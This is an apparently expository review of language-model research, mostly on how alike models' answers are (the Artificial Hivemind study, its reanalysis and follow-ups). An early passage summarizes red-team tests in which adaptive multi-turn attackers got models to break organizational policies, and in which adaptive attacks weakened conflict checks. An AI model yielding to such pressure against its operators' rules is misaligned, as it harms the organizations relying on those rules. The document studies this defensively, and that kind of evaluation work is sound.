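Jiang is first author of HieraSuite, a collection of datasets, training methods and tests for the same purpose. In May 2026 she still listed it as in submission. In her research statement, she reports that HieraSuite improved models' ability to override conflicting inputs by up to 306% and their compliance with the ranking by 66.9%, without harming their general abilities. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because a 306% improvement could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 81%.

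*PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of pluralistic alignment to organizations. A school, for instance, may want a study assistant that never edits students' essays, although most chatbots will do so. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 300 such policies for 30 industries, then tested six models on 1,100 of their rules. Jiang was the third of five authors.

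When a user directly asked for something the policy prohibited, the models broke the rules less than 4% of the time. When an automated tester adapted its approach over as many as seven turns, they broke between 25% (GPT-4o) and 84% (Qwen3-8B) of the rules, counting a rule as broken if any of up to five attempts succeeded. In ordinary conversations of several turns that ended with a prohibited request, five of the six models did about as well as they had with a single question, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main cause of the higher figures.

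A conventional moderation model would not have helped much. One built by NVIDIA researchers flagged at most 0.4% of the replies to single questions as unsafe, even when the language models had not been given the policy and clearly violated it up to 19% of the time. Editing an essay isn't harmful in general, so a filter designed to detect general harms wouldn't be expected to flag it.

GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, but less reliably than people did. On a sample of 26 replies, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.73. Varshney and colleagues noted that their hostile conversations don't resemble typical use and that they didn't test whether models refuse requests a policy allows.

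Newer models still have trouble with ranked instructions. Kariyappa and Suh, who also work at NVIDIA, told Google's Gemma 4 to answer only in English and later asked it to reply in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange in between, and never after eight. They then had models check their own inputs or replies for conflicts. With GPT-5.3, the best check reduced rule-breaking by 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% against attacks that adapted to it.

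## Measuring how alike language models' answers are

In their prize-winning paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied language models built by other developers. They asked how varied the models' answers are when a question has many good answers, such as a request for a joke or a business idea. They worried that people who keep reading similar answers will come to think and write more alike.

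Jiang and colleagues used the term "Artificial Hivemind" to describe both one model giving much the same answer each time and different models giving similar answers. They considered similarity between models more serious because users can't get much variety by switching chatbots, and developers can't get it by combining several models.

### Infinity-Chat

The queries came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues selected 37,426 harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models. They then used GPT-4o to separate queries with many good answers from those with a single best one, and to reword unclear ones. This left 26,070 open-ended queries, which they called Infinity-Chat. About 58% ask for creative writing and 15% for ideas. Others ask for advice, explanations or opinions. A query can belong to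 several categories.

Most of the experiments used 100 of these queries. Three people checked each one, and for 89 of the queries, at least two of the three agreed that it was open-ended. In 35% of their ratings, the checkers thought a query had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19%, fewer than three.

### How the comparison works

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Jiang and colleagues used an OpenAI program to produce them. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

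cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If each list had only two numbers, texts at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while those at (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

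Each model answered each of the 100 queries 50 times. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average similarity of those pairs measures how much the model repeated itself on that query. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. The researchers used settings that allowed considerable randomness in these choices, so the repetition didn't come from models always choosing the most likely word.

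### Results within and between models

The main results cover 25 models, the largest or strongest from each family. For 79% of model-query pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers to the query was above 0.8. Pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The figure was lower, at 70%, across the more than 70 models in the paper's appendix. It ranged from 20% for a very small Qwen model to 92% for Qwen-Max, a much larger one. The small models aren't necessarily more creative, because incoherent answers also differ from each other.

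Different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Jiang and colleagues give these figures as percentages, but they aren't the share of words that matched. Some answers did share whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, which come from the same company, produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

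The researchers also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to make output more varied. It excludes words that are much less likely than the top candidate, which lets the user increase randomness without producing nonsense. This reduced extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

Rephrasing a query also made little difference to how similar the answers were. Across 42 models, answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings. Answers were only slightly more varied for queries that at least one checker thought had more than 20 reasonable answers.

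### Ratings of equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each of 1,250 items. For 500 items, people chose the better of two answers, and for the other 750 they scored a single answer. Twenty-five ratings are enough to show whether people agree about an item, which an average of two or three ratings would not show.

The researchers compared the average human ratings with three kinds of score. The first, from 56 language models, measured how predictable each answer was. The others came from six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and four language models instructed to act as judges. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good, and when people disagreed.

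Jiang and colleagues think this happens because developers mostly train these models on examples where one answer is clearly better. This could also contribute to repetitive answers, because if a reward model gives a higher score to one of two equally good answers, a chatbot trained with it will learn to give that one and drop the other.

Some of the fall in agreement would happen with any scoring method, though. When human ratings are nearly equal, scores have little variation to match, so the correlation tends to fall even if the scoring is no worse. Answers that people disagree about present a similar problem, because their average ratings tend to be near the middle of the scale. The results show that model scores are a poor guide to small differences in quality, but are weaker evidence that models have particular trouble scoring answers people disagree about.

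### The reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford challenged three of the paper's main claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected new answers from 15 models and reanalyzed answers that Jiang and her co-authors had shared from 43 of the original models.

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper. Jiang's team had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, plotted the embeddings of the answers on a two-dimensional chart, and reported two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But such a chart leaves out most of the information in the embeddings, capturing only 25% to 41% of the variation in Schaeffer and colleagues' new data, which covered time and 11 other topics. Three methods of grouping the full embeddings all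 found more than two clusters.

They also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. This avoided embeddings altogether.

| | New answers (15 models) | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

More of the original answers compared time to a thief (4.5%) than to weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that the answers don't form two main groups. But their correction doesn't make the models look more original, because nine out of ten answers used the same metaphor. Time was also an unusually favorable example for the original paper, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics.

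### A stricter comparison

The second challenge concerned what counts as high similarity. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same query with answers to unrelated queries. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and probably some vocabulary, so they will look similar by this standard even if their ideas differ.

They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They found these pairs in two ways, by grouping the answers' embeddings and by having a language model label the main idea of each answer. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

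| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original study with min-p sampling | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, identified from embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, identified by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The original pairs passed the 0.8 threshold 1.9 times as often as the different-idea pairs by the first method (61.2 / 32) and 3.1 times as often by the second (61.2 / 20). A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two particular answers share an idea. But different ideas alone would not produce as many high scores as the original study found, so some convergence remains after accounting for them.

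The ratio is approximate. Jiang and colleagues describe 61.2% as a share of pairs, but it may be a share of per-query averages of those pairs, which they use elsewhere in the same analysis. The different-idea pairs also come from language models, so a writing style that many models share could raise their similarity too.

Only answers from people could show how much similarity is normal, and the original paper had none. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may just be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

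The same problem affects another of the original measurements. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a query, 50 from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people.

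### Whether rewording the prompt helps

Third, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the paper's conclusion that developers would have to change how they train models. They objected that the failure of min-p is weak evidence about other methods that don't require retraining. Schaeffer and two colleagues had also argued in 2025 that the min-p developers' own human ratings showed no increase in diversity. The original paper also offered no evidence that a change in training would work.

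They then tested five new wordings of the metaphor prompt. One asked the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose. Each wording gave more varied embeddings than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons across topics and measures. The paraphrase test in the original paper kept the meaning of each query unchanged, so it didn't cover requests for originality.

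It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that the language model couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The researchers also didn't check the quality of the new answers. Their results show that a prompt can make answers less repetitive by some measures, which undermines the claim that only training can help.

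Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced one of the main measurements. Across their 15 models and 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found. Most of these models were newer than the original ones, so the repetition has not gone away. The two groups disagree about how to interpret this similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published evidence doesn't establish that the Artificial Hivemind is real, and that they have not settled whether it is.

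### Changes to the paper's wording

The text of *Artificial Hivemind* that was online in October 2026 is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it.

| Subject | As quoted in the reanalysis | October 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | "just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Answers to unrelated queries | The paper's only point of comparison | "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence" |
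| Remedy | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | Sampling methods are "an important part of the solution", and training is another |

These changes bring the paper closer to its critics on all three points, although the main text still mentions "two primary visual clusters". Jiang and colleagues do not cite the reanalysis and may have changed the wording before it appeared, so there is no good reason to call the new text a reply. In the limitations section, they also acknowledge that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation and that they have not found the cause of the similarity.

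### Comparison with human answers

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared models' answers with human ones, which the original study had not done, though it used different prompts. It took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had at least three human answers. The researchers had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times and measured similarity with the same OpenAI embeddings as Jiang and colleagues.

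| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. That is less than half the gap between one model and different people, but it is still evidence that models are more alike than people are. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. Each of the other eight pairs included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English.

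Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike. The better a model could translate into a language, the more it repeated itself in that language compared with people. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve.

To avoid relying on one kind of embedding, Davey and colleagues also measured similarity with two other embedding programs and by counting shared four-character sequences. With each method, a single model's answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages. Models wrote about four times as much as people, but cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the results. The researchers ran these checks only on similarity among a single model's answers, so the comparison between different models still depends on one embedding program and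 on answers of very different lengths.

Each prompt has only about three human answers, so the human average for any one prompt is imprecise, but the average across all 390 prompts is more reliable. Volunteers may also have used chatbots for some answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their own trial. That would make the human answers look more alike, and the gap look smaller, than they really are.

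### Similar meaning, different form

Counting answers directly is another way to avoid the problems with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. This is clear evidence of convergence on a very open question, but one-word answers may not be a good guide to longer ones.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested whether embeddings match people's sense of similarity. Annotators rated 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, including some that the researchers had edited to vary the form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with ratings of similarity in form, such as length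 and the use of lists. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

The researchers then compared 18 models using 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated how far apart two answers were when they came from the same model, from different models, and from a random mixture of models and prompts. They combined the three distances into one score:

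N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

A score of 1 means switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again. For embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91, the highest of the 25. It was only 0.34 for a measure of shared word sequences and 0.10 for the way answers ended. Qiu and colleagues concluded that models say similar things in different words.

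The random mixture is close to the comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticized as too easy. Answers to different prompts are so far apart in meaning that the difference between 0.101, for answers from the same model, and 0.176, for answers from different models, hardly affects the score. But the second distance is about 74% larger than the first, so switching models does seem to add some variety of meaning, though a score of 0.91 makes it look negligible.

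Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed models becoming more repetitive, while 14 of 21 showed different models' answers growing further apart. Embeddings, however, showed the overall meaning of different models' answers becoming more alike. These results support the original finding that individual models repeat themselves, but suggest that whether different models are converging depends on what researchers measure.

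Their results also partly explain the cause. In the two training processes they examined, each model's habits of wording and layout first appeared when developers fine-tuned it on example answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers generally made different models' answers more similar in meaning, but it increased some differences in form and reduced others.
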